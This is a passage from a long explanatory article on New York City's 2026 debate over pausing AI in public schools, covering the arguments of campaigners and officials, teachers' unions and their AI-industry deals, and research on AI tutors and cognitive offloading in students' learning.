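The other arguments concern students directly, and the most common was that they already use AI. Nicole Brownstein, the DOE's press secretary, made this argument at the time of the April rally. In the guidance, the DOE asked whether students would have the critical thinking to deal with AI or would be "left to navigate AI alone". If a school removes its supervised tools, students can still use unsupervised ones on their phones. A guest told PBS that most high school students, and a lot of middle schoolers, already used AI in their personal lives. Chalkbeat's *How are NYC schools using AI* cites a RAND survey of students aged 12 to 29 in which about 71 percent had used at least one AI tool for school. That age range includes college students and excludes elementary school students,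 so the figure is a poor guide to how younger children use AI.

Avilés and Clancy replied that schools ban many technologies that exist in the world. They wrote that the DOE already teaches students about drugs and social media, and could teach the dangers of AI without buying it. Craig Garrett, the Williamsburg father, told BK Reader that if tobacco companies had been invited to write a vaping policy, they would have come up with "responsible vaping at school". His joke assumes the disputed point that AI has no more educational use than a vape.

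The reply also leaves out homework. Tim Requarth, the District 14 parent who had objected to Amira, agrees with the campaigners on many points. But in the National Education Policy Center's *Schools Don't Need an AI Plan. They Need a Teacher Support Plan*, he argued that the main threat to learning comes from AI outside the classroom, because a student can produce a passable essay in seconds at home. Neither vetting school software nor pausing its use would address that. Requarth wanted the city to spend as much on helping teachers redesign their lessons as it spent on AI. He also favored some exposure to AI in controlled settings, a kind of "Driver's Ed".

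The second argument is that graduates will need AI at work. Brownstein spoke of preparing students for "the workplace of the future". Julie Samuels, who heads the technology industry group Tech:NYC, made the economic case in the NYC Mayor's Office announcement of the September policy, citing a report that New York now has more tech jobs than the San Francisco Bay Area. She said young people would have to understand AI, question it and use it safely under teachers' guidance. She wanted the policy loosened to give high schoolers more than the hour a week of career tools it allowed, but she did not call for an end to the pause. She also praised the city for listening to all sides and joined its task force.

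Meijer called the idea that AI would prepare students for the future "ridiculous". She said students need to read, calculate, analyze and disagree with confidence, and that AI teaches none of that. Requarth likewise thought that schools should build foundational skills rather than train children for an uncertain economy. This argument is strong for young children, because a third grader in the spring of 2026 will not finish high school until 2035, when the software will be very different.

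The case for a moratorium is much weaker for teenagers. A student who started eleventh grade as a two-year moratorium began would spend the rest of high school under it. By May, Chancellor Samuels was considering restrictions for the youngest children, while city officials still believed that older students needed some exposure to AI. In September, according to Education Week (2026), he told reporters that schools had to prepare older students "carefully and deliberately" for a world where AI was part of daily life. Meijer wanted more restrictions in high school too, but her reason was the danger that chatbots pose to teenagers' mental health, which does not address the concern about preparing students for jobs.

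Another argument against a pause concerns the gap between rich and poor. In its guidance, the DOE argued that the students who depend most on public schools benefit most when schools use technology responsibly, and suffer first when schools don't. Parents with money can pay for a better chatbot or a private tutor who knows how to use one. If public schools offer nothing, other children may be left with free tools and no adult to guide them. Council Member Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the technology committee, spoke of closing "the digital divide" when she welcomed the guidance in March, but in June she signed the letter asking for a pause.

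Kaliris Salas-Ramirez, the neuroscientist and East Harlem parent who spoke at the April rally, argued that white families have the power to keep their children away from these products, while Black and brown children have to use them. Clancy, who reported the remark, gave no figures on who opts out. Even parents who knew the subject well could not always opt out easily. Requarth, a neuroscientist who writes about AI and the brain, learned about Amira from his son over dinner and wrote that the decision "simply was not up to me".

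Each side's view of fairness depends on whether the products work. Families who avoid a reading tutor are better off if it harms children, but if it helps, a pause most hurts children whose parents cannot buy a substitute. The reply does not address the possibility that the tutor helps, or the use of paid tools at home.

The campaigners said least about students with disabilities and English learners. The DOE's guidance mentions a student whose disability is clear "but whose classroom still lacks the right tools", and a multilingual student whose knowledge the system overlooks. Such students may be unable to take part in a lesson without software that turns speech into text or translates a worksheet. Some of this software uses AI, and the petition would pause student-facing AI without exempting these tools.

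Clancy answered with a story from a father whose child uses an assistive communication device. He told her that officials often cite disabled children to justify AI, but that those children are the most likely to be left in front of screens all day. She also described a teacher in Queens who received a set of iPads when immigrant children joined her school, along with the message that a good class was a silent one. Both stories are about schools using screens in place of teaching, which is a fair complaint. But the father's child relies on a device, and neither story covers what a student who needs such a tool should do for two years.

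An exemption would have addressed the objection without weakening the campaign much. The city included exceptions for assistive technology and multilingual learners in its September moratorium.

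## Where do teachers and their unions stand?

Teachers disagree about AI, even within the same union. On March 18, 2026, four days after the town hall, teachers met at the UFT's headquarters for AI training. Education Week described the meeting as the first training session of the National Academy for AI Instruction, which technology companies fund. Six days later, MORE-UFT, a caucus within the UFT, joined the rest of the AIM Coalition in asking the mayor to halt AI in the schools.

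### AI as a labor issue

MORE-UFT shares the coalition's worries about children and also objects to AI on behalf of teachers as workers. In the AIM Coalition's March statement, Martina Meijer, a fourth grade teacher who speaks for the caucus, wrote that educators had an "unsustainable workload" and that AI was "not the solution to this problem". She also warned of the "deskilling and deprofessionalization of teaching". In July she wrote for MORE-UFT that AI "undermines our profession".

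The evidence on workload partly supports her. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled 545 US teachers that spring, including 339 who had used AI for their work. Of those 339, 69 percent said it made them more productive, but 43 percent saved less than an hour a week or no time at all, and only 22 percent saved three hours or more. In an earlier Gallup survey, teachers who used AI frequently reported saving 5.9 hours a week. The time savings in both surveys are teachers' own estimates. AI seems to give most of its users some relief, but usually too little to fix a workload that was already unsustainable.

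Deskilling is harder to test. Meijer did not explain how it would happen, but teachers may learn what a class understands by planning lessons and reading students' work, and lose that knowledge if software does both. Most teachers in the Ipsos poll who used AI said it had improved their teaching materials, usually only a little. But a poll could miss a slow loss of skill, because teachers might not notice it themselves.

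Katie Anskat, a high school teacher and UFT member, objected to part of the DOE's March guidance. The DOE decides which AI tools schools may use, but school staff must review what the tools produce. If a tool gives false or biased information or leaks private data, she argued, the burden falls on "school based staff rather than the system that approved" it.

Human review protects students, and few teachers would want software to grade essays unchecked. But a teacher can correct a wrong date in a worksheet much more easily than she can find a privacy problem that the DOE's own reviewers missed. For example, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in the summer of 2026, it pledged to align its protections for student data with FERPA, the federal student privacy law. In August the company clarified that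 teachers who uploaded students' work might still break that law unless their district had approved it.

### Teachers who find AI useful

Jennifer Watters, a third-grade teacher at Public School 229 in Woodside, Queens, uses AI for grading and planning, and has used it to work the animated film "KPop Demon Hunters" into her lessons. She also uses it to translate for students learning English and to add audio and pictures to math tests for struggling readers. She described these uses to the Daily News in March, in an article that Government Technology republished as *New York City Public Schools Unveil Guidelines for AI Use*. Watters welcomed the DOE's guidance but thought it was "kind of late in the game" and wanted teachers to have a say in it. She spoke to colleagues during an exercise at the academy's March 18 session, according to a photo caption in Vilcarino's *Educators Feel Confident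 They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?* (2026).

Linda Noble, a social studies teacher at Brooklyn College Academy, built a customized chatbot she calls Alice. It comments on her students' work and helps her plan lessons, but she does not let it give grades. She reads each student's comments to adjust her next lesson, and reads all of them together to see how the class is doing. "AI, in that sense, is making me a better teacher," she told the Daily News. She also warned that such systems repeat biases in their data and give probable answers that are not always accurate.

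Because Noble's students never use Alice, she could keep most of her routine under a moratorium on student-facing AI. Watters, who mainly uses AI to prepare material, could too. Neither teacher's experience supports giving chatbots to third graders. Their practice conflicts more directly with Meijer's view that AI threatens the profession, because Noble uses it for planning and feedback and thinks she teaches better as a result.

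### What surveys of teachers have found

National surveys show a similar split between teachers' own use and students' use. Six in ten teachers used AI for work in the 2024–25 school year, and 32 percent used it at least weekly, Ash reported in *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*. That survey, by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, covered 2,232 public school teachers, 28 percent of whom opposed AI tools in the classroom, according to KEYT's *Survey*. In the spring of 2026, 62 percent of the teachers in the Ipsos poll had used AI for work. The two surveys used different questions, so their results can't be compared to tell whether use had grown.

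The teachers in the Ipsos poll were much less positive about what AI does for students:

| Teachers' view | Share of 545 teachers |
|---|---|
| "Mostly just a shortcut" describes students' use of AI very or extremely well | 55% |
| The same for "makes it harder" to learn critical thinking | 54% |
| The same for helping students who are behind to catch up | 3% |
| AI's overall effect on schools is negative | 40% |
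| AI's overall effect is mixed | 49% |
| AI's overall effect is positive | 9% |
| Schools should teach responsible use of AI | 78% |

The poll has a margin of error of five percentage points. Its results support a cautious policy more than a complete halt, since many of the teachers who distrust students' use of AI still want schools to teach about it. The results also do not show widespread fear for jobs, as only 20 percent of respondents thought AI would eventually reduce the need for teachers and 68 percent disagreed.

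Another Gallup and Walton survey covered 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026. Just 18 percent had received formal guidance on AI from administrators, and about a third had received no guidance of any kind, Ash and Senseman found in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*.

No published survey appears to cover New York City's teachers alone, so nobody knows how many of them supported the two-year moratorium. Statements by the UFT's leaders don't settle this, because they speak for nearly 200,000 members, including nurses, other school staff and retired teachers. The closest survey is a September 2026 poll of members by the AFT, the UFT's national parent. Its margin of error, 2.13 points, implies roughly 2,100 respondents, of whom 21 percent came from New York, apparently meaning the state. Among all respondents, 28 percent said AI was weakening critical thinking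 and social skills, and 22 percent said it was not yet a pressing concern.

### The training academy

The UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew, asked for rules in March but did not join the call for a moratorium. In a statement to the Daily News, he said AI "must be used wisely" and could not replace the connection between teachers and students. He said school communities wanted "common-sense guardrails" to protect students and their data, and he worried that education officials would use AI without proper oversight.

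By then his union was helping to train teachers to use AI through an academy it had announced with the AFT on July 8, 2025. Three companies promised the academy $23 million over five years. Microsoft pledged $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million and another $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000, according to Fortune (2025). The academy offers free workshops and online courses, and aims to reach 400,000 educators, about a tenth of American teachers, so the funding comes to less than $60 per educator. Mulgrew said at the launch that he wanted to give teachers "more one-on-one time with their students", the AFT reported.

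The companies expected to benefit too. Gerry Petrella, a Microsoft manager, said the companies could use teachers' feedback to improve their products, according to Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025). "Who's training who?" asked Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, who thought teachers' feedback would be valuable to the companies. Trevor Griffey, a labor studies lecturer at UCLA, warned that companies could use such deals to market AI to students.

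Some AFT affiliates objected to taking the money at all. In September 2025, representatives of the Los Angeles and San Francisco teachers' unions voted to oppose it. In October, the AFT's California affiliate, CFT (2025), called it "a massive conflict of interest" that undermined members who were trying to keep untested AI out of their classrooms. CFT also barred its officers and staff from accepting payment from education technology companies and asked the AFT to disclose its legal and financial dealings with those companies.

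Education Week (2026) reported that the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said trainers may use any company's tools and the companies have "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. She negotiated the deal, so she is not a neutral witness. But within a year it was clear that the companies' money had not bought the union's support for AI in every classroom.

### Weingarten's turn toward limits

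In a speech in Washington on May 27, 2026, called "Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On", Weingarten proposed ending all student-facing AI in elementary schools and banning screens, including online tests, through second grade. She also proposed keeping "social companion" chatbots, which simulate human relationships, away from anyone under 16. Older students could use AI under a teacher's supervision. She was "not calling for a total ban on AI or a Chromebook bonfire", according to AFT's *‘Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On’*. Her ten-point plan also included AI research without industry funding and a tax on large technology companies.

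*In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan* (Jones and Beam, 2026) noted that less than a year had passed since the deal with the companies, and that the ten points left out parents, although Weingarten said in the speech that parents should have a "real say". The day before the speech, Newark's school district had publicized her visit to watch elementary students use Khanmigo, an AI chatbot, according to Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology, AI restrictions* (2026). Her plan would have ended this use of the chatbot.

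In June, the board of New York State United Teachers, the AFT's state affiliate, called for limits on screen time and student-facing AI (NYSUT News, 2026). In July, the AFT's convention adopted Weingarten's plan, and delegates voted to seek protections against AI in labor contracts, according to *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026). Contract terms could address some of MORE-UFT's concerns about teachers' work that a ban on student use would not.

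When New York City announced its moratorium in September, the AFT described the city as "adopting our framework". The two policies are similar, but the city's is temporary and covers grades beyond the elementary years in Weingarten's plan. The AIM Coalition's campaign also began months before her speech.

### The agreement with Microsoft

A week after the city's announcement, on September 9, the AFT, UFT and Microsoft presented a "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard". Weingarten had signed it for the academy two days earlier, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had signed for the company. Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), Microsoft accepted ten principles for its educational AI products. These are the main obligations:

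- Microsoft may not train AI models on what students and teachers enter or upload, even after removing names, except for narrow safety and security purposes.
- It may collect only the data a product needs, and may not log keystrokes, record voice prints or build long-term profiles without a district's written approval.
- It may not sell the data or use it for advertising, and must delete it from active systems within 180 days when a district asks, with some legal and safety exceptions.
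- It may not offer chatbots designed to simulate friendship or create emotional dependence.
- Its AI may not make decisions for teachers or students without allowing for human review.
- It must notify a district within 72 hours of learning of a data breach.

A school district can enforce these terms only after adding them to its own contract with Microsoft. If the company commits a serious breach and does not fix it, the district can end the contract and seek damages. The academy has a weaker remedy. It can expel Microsoft from the standard and announce that publicly, but only if the company has had reasonable time to fix the problem and the repair has failed. It cannot expel the company just because Microsoft is still working diligently on a repair. Either the academy or a district can go to court at once to stop serious harm.

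Smith described the protections more generously at the announcement. According to *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026), he said they would take effect on November 1 for every district Microsoft works with, whether or not the district acted. The agreement does not support this. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, says that districts "can add" the protections from that date, so a district that does nothing gains no clear right to enforce them.

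The agreement also excludes general-purpose products, even when schools buy them, so it might not cover an AI assistant in ordinary office software. After removing identifying details, Microsoft may use technical data about how people use its educational products to improve them, but not to train generative AI. Sparks noted that AI models can often identify people in supposedly anonymous data by combining small clues, although researchers had not tested this on student data. The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave on 60 days' notice, but the bans on selling data and training on it are permanent.

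Weingarten's May plan called for research that the industry did not fund, but under the agreement Microsoft pays for a study of how well AI products work for different groups of students. The company may not choose the researchers or interfere with their findings, which removes much of the conflict of interest. Microsoft also agrees to defend the academy and the AFT against certain lawsuits over its products. It makes no such promise to teachers in school districts, so the agreement does not resolve Anskat's complaint about who is responsible for a tool's mistakes.

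Josh Golin, the director of Fairplay, praised the unions for acting but said Congress and the states should have done the job. He objected that the agreement leaves schools to enforce a contract, which he thought they were in no position to do. He also said in Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI, AFT and Microsoft Reach* that the agreement "elides the most important question" of whether students should use AI in school at all. Weingarten agreed that governments should legislate and said the union would keep pressing them to.

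For New York parents, the AFT's deal with Microsoft was also limited because it did not cover Amira or Google's Gemini. The AFT was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic when it announced the deal. Education Week (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to give districts more contract protections for teachers who use Claude.

Mulgrew supported the city's one-year moratorium despite the agreement. But he had said that the city's policy left questions open, including how the DOE would make sure the products it bought were safe, according to ABC7 New York's *Teachers unions, Microsoft to make 'major announcement' on AI in NYC schools* (2026). He also said that AI was not appropriate from kindergarten through eighth grade "at this point in time". Before the city considered lifting the ban, he wanted teachers already trained in AI to examine the products and decide what suited each grade. Some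 of those teachers would presumably have trained at the academy that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for.

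## Does AI help or harm children's learning?

AI tends to harm learning when students have it do their work. When they use it for explanations, hints or feedback, some learn more, while others learn no more than they would have from a textbook or ordinary practice software. Mulgrew wants teachers to examine AI products, but they would find little evidence for the youngest grades because most of the research covers teenagers and adults.

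Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a large review of this research in November 2026. Their collection had grown to 1,686 papers, from which they have so far chosen 52 with strong causal evidence. Of these, 42 examine students' own use of AI. The studies compare people who used an AI tool with similar people who used a different tool or none, so they can show what the tool itself changed. Most are randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool.

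When the campaigners wrote their petition in late 2025, both they and the DOE had much less evidence. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 strong causal studies among papers through September 2025. None tested students' use of AI in an American elementary, middle or high school. The November review added five studies that did.

### The studies behind the petition

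Haimson's petition relies on the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, for its claim that there are "no teaching and learning gains from AI use". The petition does not give the report's title or date in its text, and RAND had published several reports on AI in schools by then. The closest match is probably *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024). The researchers surveyed 1,020 teachers and 231 school districts in the fall of 2023 and interviewed 11 district leaders. No students took part. They found that 18 percent of teachers used AI for teaching and another 15 percent had tried it. They wrote that it was "not yet clear" whether generative AI would improve learning.

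Two other reports that the petition may be citing have the same problem. For one, RAND surveyed teachers and principals about their use of AI and the guidance they had. The other, from 2025, also drew on surveys. When it came out, RAND economist Christopher Doss said that AI "can be used as a very powerful complement to learning" if schools had ground rules, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). If the petition cites any of these reports, it misdescribes the report. The researchers asked adults and students what they did with AI and did not measure learning, so they could not have found that there were no gains. It would be fair to say that RAND had not shown any gains.

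The petition is more accurate about an essay-writing study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays on topics from the SAT college admissions test. The participants were 18 to 39 years old and came from Boston-area universities, according to PPC Land. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. Each participant wrote in three sessions while wearing a headset that recorded the brain's electrical activity. The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, which is how closely the signals from different parts of the brain were linked.

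Brain connectivity was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. Walker and colleagues report that the ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays, and that 83 percent of them could not quote from what they had just written, compared with 11 percent of the other participants. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without tools and the people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connectivity, although teachers gave their essays high scores.

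The petition describes this as "a significant decrease in brain activity among students". That is roughly what the researchers reported, but they compared different groups of people and did not observe AI reducing any one person's brain activity. The participants were also adults. The petition's other claim, that AI use "rewires your brain", goes well beyond the study, which recorded brain signals while people wrote and did not look for lasting changes in the brain's structure. The fourth session provides only weak evidence of a lingering effect because it included just 18 people, split between two groups.

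Other scientists doubt even the narrower result. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that the experiment needed about 159 participants to detect effects reliably. They pointed out that lower connectivity could reflect weaker motivation or a change of strategy instead of less thinking. Participants who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used no tool, which does not fit the idea that more help from a tool always does more harm to thinking. The critics also found that the MIT paper reports one result from the fourth session in opposite directions on different pages. For teachers, the most useful finding is probably that people remember little of an essay they did not really write.

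The petition also claims that students do worse when "taught" by AI instead of human teachers. Some of the trials in the Stanford reviews found otherwise. In Britain, 165 students aged 13 to 15 got math help by chat, either from a human tutor or from an AI whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. The AI group did at least as well. In Germany, 391 high school students wrote about equally well whether their feedback came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, or from their teachers. Neither trial replaced a class's teacher with AI, so the results don't show what would happen if a school did.

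*Why we need a moratorium on use of AI* (Haimson, 2026), a set of slides for a presentation the day before the April rally, cited a study that linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking. The study found a correlation, so AI may have weakened people's thinking, but people who already found critical thinking hard may also have used AI more often.

### Cognitive offloading

Most of the worry about learning comes down to cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. Writing a shopping list is a harmless example, because nobody is trying to get better at memorizing groceries. In school it can cause trouble. Suppose a seventh grader has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 for homework:

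1. She gets stuck. Without a tool, she would try to remember a method, test it and find her mistakes, and this effort is part of how she learns.
2. She pastes the equation into a chatbot and copies the answer, x = 5.
3. Her homework is correct, so she and her teacher may both think she understands it.
4. On the test she has no chatbot and has not practiced the method, so she does worse.
5. The next topic builds on this one and is now harder for her, which gives her another reason to ask the chatbot.

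NPR called the last step a "doom loop" of dependence in its coverage of a Brookings Institution report, according to Slashdot's *The Risks of AI in Schools Outweigh the Benefits, Report Says*.

Offloading can also help. Fesler and colleagues explain this with cognitive load theory, which is based on the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. If AI takes over a distracting chore, such as finding and organizing sources, a student has more attention left for the subject. But she loses the part of the work that teaches her if AI also takes over the "productive struggle". Students may not notice the loss, because practice that feels harder often leads to better memory.

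People offloaded arithmetic to calculators long before AI, but the Brookings researchers said AI "turbocharges" offloading because it can take over tasks that only people could do before (Fortune, 2026). A student with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to add, while a chatbot can do the whole word problem and explain the answer in the student's own style.

Several studies have found the test results that this theory predicts. In Brazil, 85 business students prepared a presentation with ChatGPT or with ordinary study materials. The ChatGPT users spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others, but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In England, 344 students aged 14 and 15 studied two passages by taking notes, using a chatbot, or doing both. Those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least, even though students preferred the chatbot and thought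 it had helped them more.

The largest study of offloading used records from ALEKS, a math program for students from fifth grade through college. Researchers compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 25 percent for text problems relative to graph problems, according to Walker and colleagues. A student who used to get 75 percent of such questions right would drop to about 69 percent. The study had no random assignment, but it covers 3.2 million interactions over ten years, according to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on cognitive offloading. It also shows how students behaved outside an experiment.

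Students mostly do this kind of offloading with chatbots that no school has assigned. Education Week, citing RAND surveys, reported that between May and December 2025 the share of middle schoolers who said they used AI for homework rose from 30 to 46 percent, and the share of high schoolers from 49 to 60 percent. General chatbots were far more popular with these students than tutoring programs. So the strongest evidence of harm supports Requarth's call to redesign lessons at least as much as it supports removing software from classrooms.

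### The trial in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Turkey that both sides of the New York debate can cite. Nearly 1,000 high school students had four 90-minute math sessions over a semester. In each session they practiced problems and then took an exam without help.

The researchers gave one group GPT Base, a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another group got GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but followed instructions from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

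| Group | Practice scores compared with the control group | Exam scores compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (plain chatbot) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The percentages are relative to the control group's scores. If the control group had averaged 30 out of 100 in practice, the plain chatbot group would have averaged about 44 and the tutor group about 68. If the control group had averaged 60 on the exam, the plain chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

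The plain chatbot, GPT Base, raised practice scores but lowered exam scores because only the exam measured what students could do alone. The researchers wrote that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor made copying much harder, so its users still had to do much of the thinking themselves. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that he had not expected AI to harm learning.

The practice scores overstate the trial's support for AI tutors. GPT Tutor prevented the harm and greatly improved students' practice scores, but on the exam, which they took without it, they did no better than students who had practiced with a textbook.

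In her slides, Haimson cited this trial as evidence that students' results got worse the longer they used AI. But the researchers compared two kinds of chatbot with no chatbot, and did not test the effect of longer use. The campaigners also left out the students who used GPT Tutor, who did no worse than those with no chatbot.

Later research also suggests that a good tutor doesn't always need to withhold answers. In a 2026 trial, 199 American college students who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than students whose chatbot started with encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues suggest that the information a tool gives students may matter more than whether it behaves like a tutor. GPT Tutor had guidance from teachers who knew the material, while the chatbots in the newer trial generated their own hints.

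Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning either. In another 2026 trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it. Those with AI knew more about the topic than those without it, right away and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who mostly asked for explanations than among those who had AI draft the essay. But the students chose how to use AI, so this difference may exist because more diligent students asked for more explanations.

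### Children under 14

New York's ban covers children through eighth grade, so studies of that age group matter most. Five of the studies that the November review added tested AI tools that middle school students used themselves:

| Students | AI tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6,997 in the US, grades 6–8 | Tutor with hints and explanations, inside math practice software | Slower practice, fewer questions completed, no overall gain on a later test |
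| 1,423 in Sierra Leone, grades 7–8 | Google's Gemini Guided Learning, in half of math lessons for eight weeks | Math scores 0.258 standard deviations higher |
| 2,045 in the US, grade 6 | Coursemojo, which asks questions and gives feedback in reading and writing | About 8 points higher on Tennessee's English test |
| 2,771 in the US, grade 6 | Coursemojo | 10.5 points higher on a state reading test, no significant difference on another test |
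| 241 in Germany, grades 7–9 | ChatGPT, with or without added study prompts | No significant benefit from the prompts |

The first of these is the most relevant to New York, because it was large, randomized and set in 20 American schools. The researchers also required some students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on to new material, while others could move on more freely. The AI tutor helped only under the stricter rule, and then only on one item that students had practiced. A student who can move on without mastering anything may read the hint and continue. Schools that buy an AI tutor may therefore get little from it unless they also change when the software lets students move on.

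The result from Sierra Leone is the strongest in favor of AI at this age. A gain of 0.258 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. But the students using the AI worked in pairs, and their teachers set the goals and led class discussions, while the comparison classes had standard lessons. Some of the gain may have come from the teaching method rather than the AI. Students who were already good at math gained more, so the tool could widen the gap between strong and weak students. Google, which makes the product, helped run the trial.

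The two Coursemojo studies are encouraging because they used the states' own tests instead of tests written to match the product. But neither study was randomized, so although the researchers tried to compare similar students, the schools or teachers that adopted the program may have differed in other ways. The German trial is less useful to New York because every student in it used a chatbot. It can show that the extra prompts made no difference, but not whether the students would have learned more without AI.

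Mamdani said in September that he had seen no study showing that AI helped in elementary or middle school, except for company-sponsored ones, Fortune reported. The Sierra Leone trial does not contradict him, because Google had a role in it. The Coursemojo studies would contradict him if their researchers were independent of the company. The evidence supports him better on elementary school. None of the 42 papers on students' own use tested a tool on children below fifth grade, and only the study of ALEKS records included fifth graders. But this gap also weakens confident claims of harm, since no trial in the review shows that a reading or math program with generative AI damages a second grader's thinking.

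### The best results for AI tutors

The best evidence for AI in tutoring comes from programs that kept a person involved. In one American trial, 900 tutors taught math to 1,800 students from schools with many low-income families. An AI called Tutor CoPilot suggested to some of the tutors what an expert might say next. Those tutors' students were 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, with the largest gains among students of the less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* also describes two randomized trials in which AI improved results in live math tutoring by chat, including the British trial in which human tutors checked the AI's messages.

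Supporters of AI tutors often cite two trials that are not among the 52 papers in the Stanford reviews. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues built an AI tutor for an undergraduate physics course and compared it with a class taught through active learning, in which students solve problems together during the lesson. Students learned more from the tutor, in less time. In Nigeria, World Bank researchers studied a six-week after-school program in which secondary school students practiced English with a chatbot while teachers guided them. These students did better in English than students outside the program, who had no extra lessons, so some of the benefit may have come from the additional teaching time.

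Both results show that a carefully designed AI tutor can help, but they are not enough to predict how one would affect third graders in Brooklyn. Harvard undergraduates have unusually strong study habits, and the Nigerian program added lessons that students would not otherwise have had.

Larger programs have also worked with older students. In Brazil, a year-long trial that began before ChatGPT existed tested AI feedback on essays with about 19,000 public school students. The feedback improved essay scores, and adding human graders did not improve them further. In Taiwan, 770 high school students all used the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. Those for whom the software chose practice problems based on how they were working scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than those who got the problems in a fixed order.

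AI that only teachers use can affect students too. Researchers in Turkey gave some of 193 teachers a chatbot for lesson planning, assessment and other work for one semester. Their students, in grades 5 to 12, became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. Exam scores did not change on average, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers. Most teachers used the chatbot to produce materials and edited them little, which may be similar to students copying answers. These findings fit Meijer's worry about deskilling better than anything in the surveys of teachers, though the trial did not measure the teachers' skills directly.

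In a trial in England, science teachers who had ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 25 fewer minutes a week preparing lessons, or 31 percent less time, with no loss of quality in their lesson plans. The trial did not show whether their students learned more.

### Amira

None of the 52 papers that Walker and colleagues list is about Amira, the reading tutor that New York parents argued about most. They may have missed evaluations of it, because they collected papers mainly from a website where researchers share work before publication, and their update excluded AI tools that do not generate content. The Stanford reviews therefore do not support the company's description of Amira as a proven product, but they do not show that it fails either.

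The research on chatbots is also weak evidence about Amira, because children use it so differently. A child can avoid writing by copying a chatbot's essay, but still has to read aloud when using Amira. Children could offload a little of the work if they learned to pause until the program said a hard word. To find out whether that matters, researchers would need to compare children who use Amira with children who spend the same minutes reading to an adult or a classmate, and test both groups without the software. Almost any program would look good if the comparison group got no extra reading practice.

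### The Brookings report

In January 2026, the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, published a report on AI and students. It concluded that "the risks of utilizing generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits", but limited this conclusion to AI "at this point in its trajectory". The researchers interviewed or consulted more than 500 students, teachers, parents, education leaders and technologists across 50 countries and reviewed more than 400 studies. They also used a Delphi panel, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see one another's views, to find where the experts agreed.

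The conclusion is therefore a judgment by experts who had read and heard a great deal, not a measurement. The researchers thought the risks differed in kind from the benefits, because the risks "undermine children's foundational development" and could keep children from getting the benefits at all. For instance, a student who never learns to judge arguments cannot make much use of the ones a chatbot supplies. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on how often AI stops children from developing such skills. Mary Burns, who co-wrote the report, told Fortune that she "absolutely" believed there was a decline in critical thinking, reading and writing. The trials so far have mostly measured what students remember after a few minutes or weeks, so they can neither confirm nor rule out a decline over years.

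The report also describes benefits. AI can save teachers time on worksheets, translations and emails to parents, and it can reach children shut out of school, such as girls in Afghanistan, according to Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026). Reaching those girls is a large benefit to them, but it matters less in New York City, where every child can go to school.

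Both sides in New York used the report. In its March statement, the AIM Coalition quoted the main conclusion and complained that the DOE's guidance cited the report but left that conclusion out. In June, the City Council members who asked for a pause quoted the report in their letter, which Class Size Matters posted. The DOE later listed the report as a resource for families on the web page about its September policy.

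Both sides could find support in Brookings' *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026). Its conclusion favors caution, as the campaigners said. But its recommendations include designing tools together with teachers, students and parents, and using AI tools that "teach, not tell", which makes sense only if schools go on using some AI. The petition's complete two-year halt is one way to act on the report's warning, but the recommendations lean toward choosing better tools.

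### Companion chatbots and mental health

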